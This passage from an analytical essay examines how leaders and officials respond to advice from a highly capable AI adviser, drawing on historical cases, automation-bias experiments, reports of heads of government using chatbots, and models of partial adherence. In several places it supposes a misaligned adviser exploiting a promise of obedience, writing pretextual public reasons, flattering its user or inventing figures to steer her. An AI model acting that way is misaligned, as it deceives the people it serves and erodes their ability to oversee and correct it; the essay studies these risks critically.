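A later government suffered for this even though it was probably right. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible, and the prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. He acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote 285 to 272.

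The Iraq case shows that a government can sometimes win consent for a war on trust alone, at least from its own legislature. An oracle's user might manage it too, but she would find it harder to answer doubters. Senators who doubted the Iraq estimate could have questioned the analysts who wrote it and read the dissent. An oracle's advice might have no human author to question, and the system's own replies would do little to persuade someone who already doubted it.

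The American warnings about Ukraine are a better model, because publishing them turned secret evidence into a prediction that everyone could check within weeks. A leader could likewise publish her oracle's forecasts long before she needed anyone to trust its plans.

### Three ways round the barrier, and what they cost

A leader can act in secret. During the Second World War, Allied commanders relied for years on decoded German messages, known as Ultra, that they could not mention in public. Before attacking a convoy that the decoders had located, the British often sent an aircraft over it so the enemy would think a pilot had spotted it. The public learned of Ultra only in 1974. Secrecy worked because few people had to cooperate knowingly and because commanders could confirm that the convoys were there.

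Secrecy also excludes people who might have noticed a mistake, and its exposure can lead to limits on later leaders. President Nixon bombed Cambodia in secret from 1969, and the air force falsified records to hide it. The disclosure in 1973 strengthened support for the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over his veto that year. Many of an oracle's recommendations, such as abandoning a city, could not be kept secret.

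A leader can also act on the oracle's advice and give a more familiar reason afterwards. The commander might announce that she is leaving the city because the garrison is short of supplies. The shortage might be real, even though the oracle's argument concerned the enemy's plans eighteen months later. But if the railway reopens and supplies can get through, the public will expect her to go back, and she will have to invent another reason or abandon the plan. Her officers, who believe the official account, may also make decisions that make sense given that account but ruin the real plan.

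American courts guard against this in ordinary government. Since 1943 they have judged an agency's decision only on the reasons it gave at the time, ignoring better ones that its lawyers think of later. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the stated purpose, enforcing voting rights, appeared contrived. A very capable adviser would make the temptation stronger, because it could write a convincing public reason for almost any plan. A minister might then struggle to remember which reasons had persuaded her, and a misaligned adviser would have an easy way to get its plans through parliament.

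The most honest approach is to ask the public, before any crisis, to agree to follow a system that has passed agreed tests. The United States did something similar with human advisers to close military bases, which members of Congress usually fight to keep in their own districts. Starting in 1988, Congress let independent commissions draw up lists of closures. Each list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it, and hundreds of sites closed. Members found this easier to accept because they agreed to the procedure before they knew whose bases would close.

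However, the commissions published their criteria and held hearings, so they gave reasons as well as following a procedure. They also dealt with similar decisions many times, whereas nobody could say in advance whether the tests were relevant to a decision without precedent. The people who stood to lose most would have a strong reason to break the agreement, and a legislature can usually repeal what it has passed. The worst problem is that a misaligned adviser could wait for a public promise to obey it and then exploit that promise. The government could keep the right to refuse advice, but then it would have to explain why each time it chose not to refuse.

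### Democracies and autocracies

Autocrats need consent from fewer people, but they still need it. In 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader, and the complaints they had prepared included his gamble in sending missiles to Cuba. General Leopoldo Galtieri lost power in Argentina within days of defeat in the Falklands in 1982. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin had his senior officials state on television that they supported recognising two breakaway regions, which made it harder for them to blame him alone later. When he called up reservists that September, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country.

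The political scientist Jessica Weeks distinguishes autocrats who answer to a party or a group of officers from those who personally control the army and the party. In her research, regimes whose civilian elites could punish the leader were about as careful in starting wars as democracies. Personal dictators such as Saddam Hussein started more wars, lost more of them and were less likely to lose office afterwards. Such a leader could order the retreat from the city without persuading anyone, although he would still need officers willing to carry out an order they thought absurd.

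A dictator's freedom to act without giving reasons would help him most if the oracle's advice was good. But having to give reasons also stops bad plans, and may stop more of them than good ones. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won 93% of the wars they started, compared with about 60% for dictatorships, and argued that the need for public consent makes democratic leaders choose their wars more carefully. Alexander Downes later reanalysed the data and found that the advantage was not reliable once he included draws. If Reiter and Stam are right even in part, a dictator who followed his oracle without having to explain himself would gain from its best advice sooner than a democratic rival, but fewer people could stop him when the advice was wrong.

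## What leaders and officials do with AI advice now

Presidents, generals and chief executives have begun to consult chatbots, so there is now some evidence about leaders themselves. Most of it is weak because it comes largely from interviews, anonymous sources, and surveys that software companies paid for. It also rarely shows what the leader intended to do before asking.

### Confirming and contrary advice

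*Confirming advice* recommends what a leader is already inclined to do. *Contrary advice* recommends something else. Contrary advice can still be easy to take if the leader can check it or if little depends on it, as when a minister is advised to move a speech from the evening to the morning. Counterintuitive advice is harder to take.

Suppose a president asks an oracle about 100 decisions. In 80 of them it recommends what she had already planned, and she goes ahead. In the other 20 it recommends something else, and she follows it twice. Her decisions match its recommendations 82% of the time, but she follows contrary advice only 10% of the time. If she followed contrary advice in 18 of the 20 cases, or 90% of the time, the overall match would rise only to 98%.

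We can therefore tell little from reports that a leader uses AI a great deal, or usually agrees with it, about how willing that leader is to follow contrary advice. On the simple account of the gain, advice that confirms a leader's plan adds nothing. It may also do harm if it makes the leader surer of a bad plan.

### Two simulated crises over Taiwan

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presented a scenario of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to experts on technology and the region. In the scenario, a hypothetical AI assistant joins a meeting of the US National Security Council, where it can propose military actions and explain their likely consequences.

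The experts immediately asked how the system worked. They wanted to know why it made its recommendations before they would place any confidence in them. Hill and Blair's scheme of independent systems is meant to avoid this demand. The experts also wanted to compare the AI's advice with that of the people in the room. The AI became "just another voice in the process", and the extra questions it raised could have slowed the decision.

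The opposite worry also came up at the workshop. One expert compared an AI at the meeting to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, whose reputation could intimidate a room. If officials thought the AI knew everything, an analyst might hesitate to disagree with it, especially when time was short. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agency that owned the system, probably the Defense Department because it has the most money, could gain influence over the others.

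These two reactions fit different advisers. People would have to be persuaded to consider advice from an unfamiliar system, but those with good objections could keep quiet if the system had a reputation for being superhuman. The workshop is weak evidence for either reaction, because the adviser was imaginary, the participants were experts rather than leaders, and the article doesn't report how many held each view.

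In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones compared the decisions that human players and an AI made in another simulated conflict over Taiwan. The humans consistently tried to raise the stakes and signal that they would confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. If the AI had been advising those players, it would presumably have often advised against what they chose to do. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have listened or whose approach was right, and Jaffer and Jones have concerns about the AI's reliability.

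### Aircraft, cadets and the public

Experiments give firmer numbers, though on a much smaller decision. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used features such as wing shape to judge whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

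Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after its suggestion 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. A leader who has recently started using chatbots might therefore be more easily swayed than one who has never used them or one who knows them well. However, the differences are small, and few participants were near the top of the scale for knowledge and experience. The rates also appear to include cases where the AI agreed with the person, so people probably changed their answers more often than this when it disagreed.

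For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Young members of the public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
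| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Trials in which they did not switch to the AI's correct answer | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI into a mistake. They also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or a machine. This suggests that young officers respond to evidence of quality, and so might listen to an oracle with a good record.

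Kahn and colleagues call the last row "algorithm aversion" and conclude that both cadets and the public were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They acknowledge that the measure is rough, because people may keep an answer out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the AI. The measure seems to have a larger problem. They describe the analysis as covering cases where the AI contradicted the cadet, but its 516 trials are very close to the 524 expected if it covered every easier trial with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9). If it did, a cadet who was right from the start, and whom the AI agreed with, would count as having rejected correct advice.

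As a rough correction, suppose the AI was right in half of the 516 trials and the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice. About 199 of the AI's 258 correct suggestions would then have just confirmed the cadet's answer, and the cadets would have turned down about 30 of the other 59, or half. If their first answers were right 85% of the time, they would have turned down only about a quarter of the correct suggestions that contradicted them. The experiment therefore leaves open how often these future officers refuse correct advice that contradicts their own answer.

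The study also analyzed only trials in which a cadet could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. The cadets had no long-held beliefs about whether a particular aircraft was friendly, but a general deciding whether to give up a city already has firm views and has no guide to check the advice against.

### What heads of government have asked chatbots

Ulf Kristersson is probably the best-documented example of a head of government using a chatbot for advice. In August 2025, when he was Sweden's prime minister, he told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that voters had not elected ChatGPT, and his spokesman replied that Kristersson did not give the chatbots sensitive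 information.

Kristersson described his own habits on the record, so there is little reason to doubt him. He said he asks for contrary views, but he did not name a decision that an AI answer had changed, and a leader can consider the opposite of a policy without acting on it.

Written records are even better evidence. *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and published it in March 2025. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. These are sensible uses, and little depended on the answers.

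The highest-stakes case is also the most weakly sourced. In October 2026 *TIME* magazine reported that President Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy during a secret Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an unnamed official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate.

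American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials told *TIME* that Trump concluded Grok was ingenious.

Nobody in the passage claims that Grok recommended the operation or that its answer decided the matter. Trump was already using force against Venezuela when he asked Grok to forecast one consequence, and the forecast was favourable. Later retellings gave the forecast a larger role. According to a subheading in Haber's *Trump’ın Maduro operasyonu öncesi Grok’a sorduğu soru ortaya çıktı* (2026), from a Turkish news outlet, Trump gave the order once he had the answer. *TIME*'s text supports only the sequence of events, not that the answer led to the order.

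Even if the answer did encourage him, it confirmed what he already thought. Musk, whose company built Grok, was at the meeting, and he had quarrelled publicly with Maduro in 2024. There is no evidence that this affected what Grok wrote, but a careful leader would want to know about such an interest.

The forecast's success should not have impressed Trump much. Suppose an excellent adviser would have predicted celebrations 95% of the time and a mediocre one 80% of the time, since Maduro was known to be unpopular. A president who thought the two equally likely should then raise the chance that his adviser was excellent from 50% to only 54%. The success of the operation itself, rather than the chatbot's forecast, may have had more effect. RTVI's *Трамп перед захватом Мадуро встретился с Маском и советовался с Grok* summarises a *TIME* journalist's view that the operation in Venezuela persuaded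 Trump that bold decisions work where caution has failed, and that the attack on Iran then showed how fast such confidence can become arrogance.

### Military planning in 2026

Armed forces use AI far more systematically. The main American system, Maven, combines data from many sensors to find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a press report that US Central Command used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, and that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They regard such systems as a key reason American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the Iran war, an army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the invasion of Iraq.

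This is strong evidence that commanders will act on an AI's output when lives are at stake, but much weaker evidence about how they would treat counterintuitive advice. The commanders had already decided to attack Iran, and Maven helped them do it faster. Officers could also compare many of its suggestions with images of the target. The number of targets struck doesn't show how many suggestions officers rejected, or whether they had time to judge them properly.

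Some commanders also consult ordinary chatbots. Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that he and "Chat" had become close and that he was using AI to explore how he makes decisions. Like Kristersson, he was describing his own use, and he gave no example of an order that AI had changed.

### Surveys of executives

In August 2026 Charter, a research and media company that covers the workplace, surveyed American office workers who use AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that executives were twice as likely as ordinary staff to trust AI over their own judgement. *Axios* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), a Russian news agency's summary of Peck's article, gives the shares as 32.8% of 503 executives, 34.8% of 1,547 managers and 16.3% of 2,952 other employees.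 *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that the youngest workers were more sceptical.

Other surveys come from companies that sell software. In ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*, 62% of British business leaders told the data company Confluent that they use AI to make most of their decisions. Futurism reports that what appears to be the same survey had a sample of only 200. *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (Semafor, 2026) describes a survey for the analytics company SAS, and *Business leaders still don't trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows* (Kulp, 2025) describes one by the automation company Workato and *Harvard Business Review*.

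| Survey | Did a software vendor commission or run it? | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | No | 503 executives who use AI | 33% trust AI over their own judgement |
| Confluent | Yes | 200 British business leaders | 70% second-guess themselves when AI disagrees |
| SAS | Yes | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries | 66% trust AI agents, and about 75% trust generative AI |
| Workato | Yes, with *Harvard Business Review* | More than 600 technology leaders | 6% fully trust agents with essential processes |

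The share of leaders who trust AI ranges from 6% to 75%, depending on the question. The SAS respondents had less trust in AI agents, which can act by themselves, than in generative AI in general. This might favour a system that only advises. The vendors also tend to ask questions that favour their products. For example, Confluent sells technology that supplies AI systems with up-to-date data, and 91% of its respondents said they would feel more confident using AI with such data.

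Charter's survey is the most credible of the four, but it left out people who do not use AI. It also relied on self-reports and did not check whether executives follow AI's recommendations on important decisions. In Logg's experiments, professional forecasters took less algorithmic advice than lay people did, so executives may defer less in practice than they claim. Charter suggests that executives turn to AI because they are under pressure to answer many questions quickly. If so, they may trust it mostly on matters where they have no firm view.

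Executives may also be enthusiastic about AI because they know the tools less well than their staff do. The economist Nicholas Bloom, whose data show that executives expect more from AI than employees do, offers this as one of two explanations (Fortune, 2026). An executive who trusts AI for that reason might lose confidence after seeing it fail.

Confluent's 70% figure comes closest to measuring how leaders respond to contrary advice, but it includes leaders who second-guessed a decision without reversing it. For example, it would include a chief executive who hesitated to buy a rival because a chatbot advised against it, asked her finance director, and then bought the company anyway.

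### When a machine contradicts the person in charge

None of the leaders described above is known to have acted on an AI's advice against their own inclination. The clearest cases of a machine's output contradicting the judgment of someone in a position to use force are older and involve officers reading warning systems. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also rejected his computers' output when they reported that American missiles were on their way, and he correctly judged it a false alarm.

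Both men had minutes to decide, and their systems reported facts rather than recommending a strategy. We also can't tell from two famous cases how often officers are right to overrule a machine.

Some leaders may have followed contrary advice from an AI without it becoming public. They would have good reason to keep quiet, because they would want the credit if the decision went well and would look foolish for abandoning their own judgement if it went badly. Kyle's chatbot history became public only because a journalist requested it, and such a history records what a minister asked but not what he had intended to do.

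A government could easily collect the missing evidence by having ministers write down what they intend to do before they read the AI's advice, as the *Diplomacy* players did. After a few hundred decisions, it would know how often ministers changed their minds after reading the advice, and on which subjects. But ministers might refuse, because the records would also show every time they had overruled advice that turned out to be right.

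## What happens when only part of a plan is followed

A minister who follows half of an adviser's recommendations may not get half of the benefit. The simple account of the gain applies only to independent recommendations, such as a tariff, a speech and a new ambassador. When the recommendations form a connected plan, a leader who drops the step she likes least may do worse than if she had never asked for advice.

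### The theory of second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster asked what people should do when one condition for the best possible outcome cannot be met. Suranovic's *The Theory of the Second-Best* explains that the other conditions then generally change too. Meeting the remaining original conditions may therefore make things worse. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of someone who starts making a chocolate cake and finds there is no chocolate. The best course is to buy a cake or choose another recipe rather than carry on with the other ingredients.

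Lancaster's example, which Gradoz quotes, was an economy with three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly whose price the government sets. The textbook rule is to set that price equal to the cost of supplying one more unit. Lancaster showed that the government should generally set it higher because of the other monopoly.

Suppose an airline charges €100 for a seat that costs it €60, while competing bus companies charge exactly what a seat costs them. The government sets the fare for a train seat that costs €80 to provide. At a fare of €80, some people take the train only because the airline overcharges, and the country spends €80 on a journey that could have cost it €60. A higher fare sends some of them back to the plane but pushes others onto the bus. Suppose half of the passengers who leave the train would fly. The country gains €40, the airline's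 markup, from each passenger who switches to the plane, so the average gain per departing passenger is €20. Raising the fare benefits the country until the train's own markup reaches €20, so the best fare is €100 rather than €80.

Suppose an oracle advises a commander to give up a city, move the garrison to a mountain pass and cut the railway behind the enemy. She accepts the first two steps but refuses to cut the railway, because it also carries food to civilians. Leaving the city might then give the enemy a supply base with a working railway. Given her refusal, the best plan could be to hold the city, as her staff had wanted.

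The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the best nor the second-best outcome is achievable, meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is still the best policy in quite general circumstances. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that the effect of any one change depends on its context. Ng's argument applies to people who cannot work out the second-best plan, but an oracle probably could. A commander who refuses a step should therefore tell the oracle and ask for a new plan instead of carrying out the rest of the old one.

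*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics of the theorem of the second best from its economic interpretation and offers a template for applying it in other fields. It also finds that the theorem's implications in any field are more specific than people usually think, so a dropped step does not always spoil a plan. For instance, if two steps guard against the same danger, a leader can often skip one with little harm.

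### Steps that pay only together

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the opposite case, in which steps reinforce one another. Two choices are complementary if making one of them raises the return from making the other:

value of both − value of A alone ≥ value of B alone − value of neither

In a 1990 paper they used this idea to explain why modern manufacturers tended to change many practices at once, such as buying flexible machines, making smaller batches and holding less stock. Suppose buying flexible machines alone would lower a factory's profit by 2 units, because it would still make large batches of the same product. Making small batches alone would lower it by 1, because the old machines take hours to reset. Doing both would raise it by 4. Switching to small batches therefore lowers profit by 1 unit if the factory has its old machines, but raises it by 6 if it already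 has flexible ones.

A manager who tried each change separately would reject both. In a later paper, Milgrom and Roberts discussed General Motors, which spent heavily on robots in the 1980s but kept most of its old working practices and gained little from the robots.

A cautious leader would naturally test an oracle by trying one step of its plan. If the steps work only in combination, the trial will fail even though the plan is good, and she will have what looks like a good reason to distrust the oracle.

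### The arithmetic of a five-step plan

Suppose a plan has five steps. It gains 10 units if the leader completes all of them and loses 5 if she drops any. She follows each step with probability a, her adherence, and decides on each one independently. She completes the plan with probability a⁵, so its average value is

10a⁵ − 5(1 − a⁵) = 15a⁵ − 5

This is better than doing nothing only if a⁵ is more than 1/3, so a must exceed about 0.80. A more modest plan has five independent steps worth 0.8 each, so its average value is 4a.

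| Chance of following each step | Chance of completing all five | Value of the bold plan | Value of the modest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 77% | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 59% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 33% | −0.1 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 24% | −1.4 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 3% | −4.5 | 2.0 |

Even a leader who followed nine steps in ten would lose about 60% of the bold plan's value. Longer plans need higher adherence. With the same gain and loss, a ten-step plan is worth starting only if adherence is at least 0.90, and a 20-step plan only if it is at least 0.95.

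Real plans mix ordinary steps with counterintuitive ones. If the leader followed each of four ordinary steps 90% of the time and a counterintuitive fifth step 10% of the time, as in the first example of an oracle's gain, she would complete the plan only 6.6% of the time. The plan's average value would be −4.0.

The loss also depends on when she stops. If she gives up the whole plan at the first step she dislikes, she loses nothing by refusing the first step, and the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.76. She would do far better to decide once, at the start, whether to carry out everything. If she said yes 75% of the time and kept her word, the bold plan would be worth 7.5 on average instead of −1.4. But such a promise is hard to keep for eighteen months, through elections and changes of staff. Keeping it would also stop her from turning back if the adviser proved misaligned.

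### Advice for people who sometimes deviate

Companies have had this problem with advisers much simpler than a superhuman AI. In one field experiment, merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites this result and asks what an algorithm should recommend if it expects people to deviate from its advice.

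They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each moment the decision maker is in some state, such as a patient's condition, and chooses an action. The action brings a reward and leads, perhaps with some randomness, to the next state. Later rewards count for less, by a fixed discount factor each period. The person has a baseline policy, meaning what she does in each state when left alone, and the algorithm recommends another policy. At each step she follows the recommendation with probability a and her baseline otherwise:

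what she does = a × recommended policy + (1 − a) × baseline policy

The model does not include her reasons for deviating. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best recommendation is the same whether she deviates at random or in the most damaging way possible, as long as she follows the advice at least a fraction a of the time.

Their main example has a safe route that a person normally takes and a slightly better one that she does not know well, such as a newly introduced treatment. Both can lead to the same good result, but the new route adds a small bonus on the way. If she falls back on her usual habits halfway along it, she ends up permanently in a bad state. With a discount factor of 0.5, the usual route is worth 0.50, and the new one is worth 0.55 if she follows it throughout. If she follows the advice with probability a at each step, recommending the new route is worth 0.5 +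 a(a − 0.95).

| Adherence | Value of recommending the new route |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 75% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.55 |

Following the advice about half the time does the most harm here, because people then often start on the new route and revert to old habits at the worst moment. Someone who ignores the adviser never starts on that route, and someone who always obeys reaches the end safely.

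The loss from partial adherence can be far larger than the gain from perfect adherence. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the distant future much more weight, perfect adherence gains about 0.1 over the usual route, but 99% adherence loses about 1.8. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any level of imperfect adherence and any size of loss, there is a problem in which recommending the ideal plan leaves the person at least that much worse off than her current practice would.

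That result describes the worst case, and the paper's simulations of less extreme problems found smaller effects. In one, the owner of a machine must decide when to repair it. If the owner's habit is never to repair it, the ideal plan remains the best advice as long as adherence is at least 88%. Below that, recommending the ideal plan yields as much as 13% less than the best advice for the owner's real adherence. For an owner with more sensible habits, the gap was at most 4%. In a simulation of drug doses, the gap ranged from almost nothing to 6.5%, depending on the habit.

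The harm from following only part of a plan depends heavily on what people do when they are not following it. A commander may have excellent habits for the kind of war she trained for, but a counterintuitive plan is likely to take her into situations where she has no useful habits.

### How the best advice changes

If the adviser knows how often a person deviates, it can allow for this when it calculates each recommendation. It treats "recommend the new route" as an action that leads to the new route with probability a and to the person's usual choice otherwise, and then picks whatever does best on average. In the example, the formula for the return implies that the adviser should recommend the new route only above an adherence of 95%. Below that it should tell her to carry on as before. (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet put the switch at 90%, but at that level their own formula gives the new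 route a lower value than the old one.)

Advice adjusted for partial adherence never does worse than current practice, and its value never falls as adherence rises. The recommended plan stays the same over a range of adherence levels and then switches to a different one. An adviser that doesn't know the exact level should plan for the lowest one it considers plausible.

When decisions don't affect one another, an AI doesn't need to adjust its advice for the chance that some of it will be ignored. If a doctor's treatment of one patient does not affect the next, for example, the best advice for each patient is the same however often she ignores it.

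Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe cases in which following only part of the advice helps, because the person's habits make up for faults in it. The closer the advice is to the best possible plan, the less the person can gain by departing from it, and if it is already the best, they can gain nothing.

To use any of this, an oracle would have to estimate how often its user follows its advice. It would learn nothing when the user would have done the same thing anyway, so a head of government who mostly asks for confirmation would give it little to learn from.

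### When the adviser should stay silent

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the model by letting the adviser give no advice and leave the decision to the person. It also lets adherence vary with the situation and the recommendation, so a person might accept one suggestion readily and almost never accept another.

Constant advice can be a nuisance, so the method attaches a fixed penalty to each recommendation. The adviser speaks only when following its advice from that point on would improve the result by at least the penalty, compared with the person finishing without advice. Someone could set a high penalty to hear only about the most critical moments and lower it to hear more.

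Advice is unnecessary when a person is already doing nearly as well as possible, and also when she is doing badly but is unlikely to listen. An oracle that withheld unnecessary advice would therefore give the least advice to a leader who was both mistaken and stubborn, which is uncomfortable for governments. If it predicted that a commander was about to lose a war but would almost certainly reject its advice, it might give no warning, and nobody could later tell whether it had predicted the defeat. A government would probably want such warnings even when they were unlikely to change anything, since a cabinet or a successor might listen.

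One of Chen's methods estimates how likely a person is to follow advice by first assuming that she will follow all of it, then lowering the estimate as she refuses. This is efficient when the adviser can repeat the same task many times. An adviser using it with a head of state would start with the boldest plans, when she had the least reason to follow them to the end.

### Chess engines built for a weaker partner

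Chess players often take a move from an engine and then cannot follow it up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tested whether an engine could do better by allowing for a weaker partner. They used two chess variants in which a strong and a weak player share one side of the board.

In *tag team*, a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and the partners may not consult each other. In *hand and brain*, the strong partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses which one to move and where. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain, he often picks a worse move because it suits his partner better.

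The weak partner was Maia, an engine that imitates human players. The version used here learned from the games of people rated about 1100, who are better than only about 20% of players on the website Lichess. The standard strong partner was Leela, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, which played at an estimated rating of 3050. Hamade and colleagues built three rivals to Leela:

- *Tree* looks ahead by assuming that everyone plays like Maia.
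- *Expector* looks two moves ahead and averages over who might make them.
- *Attuned* is Leela retrained on 10,000 games in which it had shared a side with Maia.

Each rival teamed up with Maia and played against Leela and another copy of Maia. Scores are the share of available points, with a draw counting as half. Each comparison used 1,000 to 10,000 games.

| Partner for Maia | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela in ordinary chess |
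|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 4.5–12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three beat Leela in shared play, although Leela easily beat them in ordinary chess. They did not win just by being weaker and so more like their partner, since a second Maia did very badly. In tag team, Expector's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Expector's partner lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

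Part of the gain came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A version of Expector that only tried to trick the other side's weak player scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its own partner scored 57%. The 57% score is the better guide to how much an adviser could help its user by accommodating her. A rival leader who made human mistakes could also fall into traps, but one who let her own oracle decide everything would not.

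The engines needed a fairly good model of their partner. Hamade and colleagues tested Expector with imitations of 23 individual people, giving it only a general model of players at a similar level. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still clearly won with 18 of them. With a weak engine of a quite different design, Expector lost, scoring 44%. Engines built for a player rated 1900 still did well with the 1100 player, but engines built for the 1100 player often did badly with the 1900 player. Hamade and colleagues suspect that engines built for the weaker player took risks to exploit errors that the stronger one did not make. An oracle that underestimated its user could make a similar mistake.

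These experiments used no human players, and Maia never refused advice. In tag team, it took its turn without receiving any. The results therefore bear on whether a weaker player can continue a plan, rather than on whether a leader will accept one. An oracle would face both problems. A president might enthusiastically adopt the first three steps of a diplomatic plan and then mishandle the fourth in a private conversation with another head of state.

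### What an accommodating adviser gives up

An adviser that expects refusal will favor plans that still work if the leader skips a step. These plans tend to have fewer steps and stay closer to what she would have done anyway. Advice that allows for refusal can help. Workers at the online retailer Alibaba often overruled a system that recommended box sizes for orders. When researchers changed the recommendations that workers were most likely to overrule, overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet.

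Allowing for partial adherence means losing the part of the advantage that only bold plans can deliver. In the five-step example, an oracle whose user follows 75% of steps should recommend the modest plan, for an average gain of 3.0 instead of the 10 that the bold plan would bring with perfect adherence. Players in the *Diplomacy* study accepted suggested moves much less often. At the novices' rate of 33%, the modest plan's average gain would be only 1.3.

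The leader may not notice the loss, because she would see sensible recommendations that mostly work and not the plans the oracle had set aside. She would also have no chance to show that she could be bolder, so the oracle might never correct its low estimate of how closely she would follow its advice. Meanwhile, a rival who had committed to following an equally good oracle would receive different advice.

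### Whether accommodation is a form of steering

An adviser that adjusts to its user chooses its words partly for their effect on her. If a president asks for the best plan and the adviser tells her only about a more modest one, it has not answered her question. It has in effect decided that she is not capable of the better plan, without giving her a chance to disagree.

Human advisers do something similar. The World Health Organization has noted that as few as half of patients with a chronic illness keep to their treatment in the long run. A doctor who knows this may prescribe one pill a day instead of a slightly better drug that the patient must take four times a day. Most patients would welcome this choice, which serves their own aim, and the doctor would normally explain it if asked.

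Steering becomes a more serious worry once the oracle can influence adherence. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that trying to raise adherence is always worthwhile. In the five-step example, raising a leader's adherence from 75% to 95% would increase the value of the best available advice from 3.0 to 6.6, a gain larger than the value of the original advice. Even an aligned oracle would therefore have a motive to change her adherence. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that their adviser treats the person's habits and adherence as fixed. That assumption would not hold for an oracle that talked to a president every day for years. It could raise her adherence honestly, by making forecasts she could check. It could also flatter her, or recommend easy successes for a while before introducing its real plan.

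In the chess experiments, Expector used the same predictions of a weak player's next move to help its partner and to trap its opponent, and it was better at trapping. This is a reason for caution, because an oracle that knew exactly where its user would go wrong could design a plan to allow for those mistakes or to exploit them.

Disclosure would remove much of the objection. The oracle could give the president both plans, along with its estimate of how likely she is to complete each one. She could then choose the modest plan knowingly, or tell the oracle that its estimate was wrong and commit to the bold one. But the comparison would put pressure on her, because the oracle would be telling her that her reluctance was losing the country 7 units out of 10. She could not check that figure, and a misaligned oracle could invent it.
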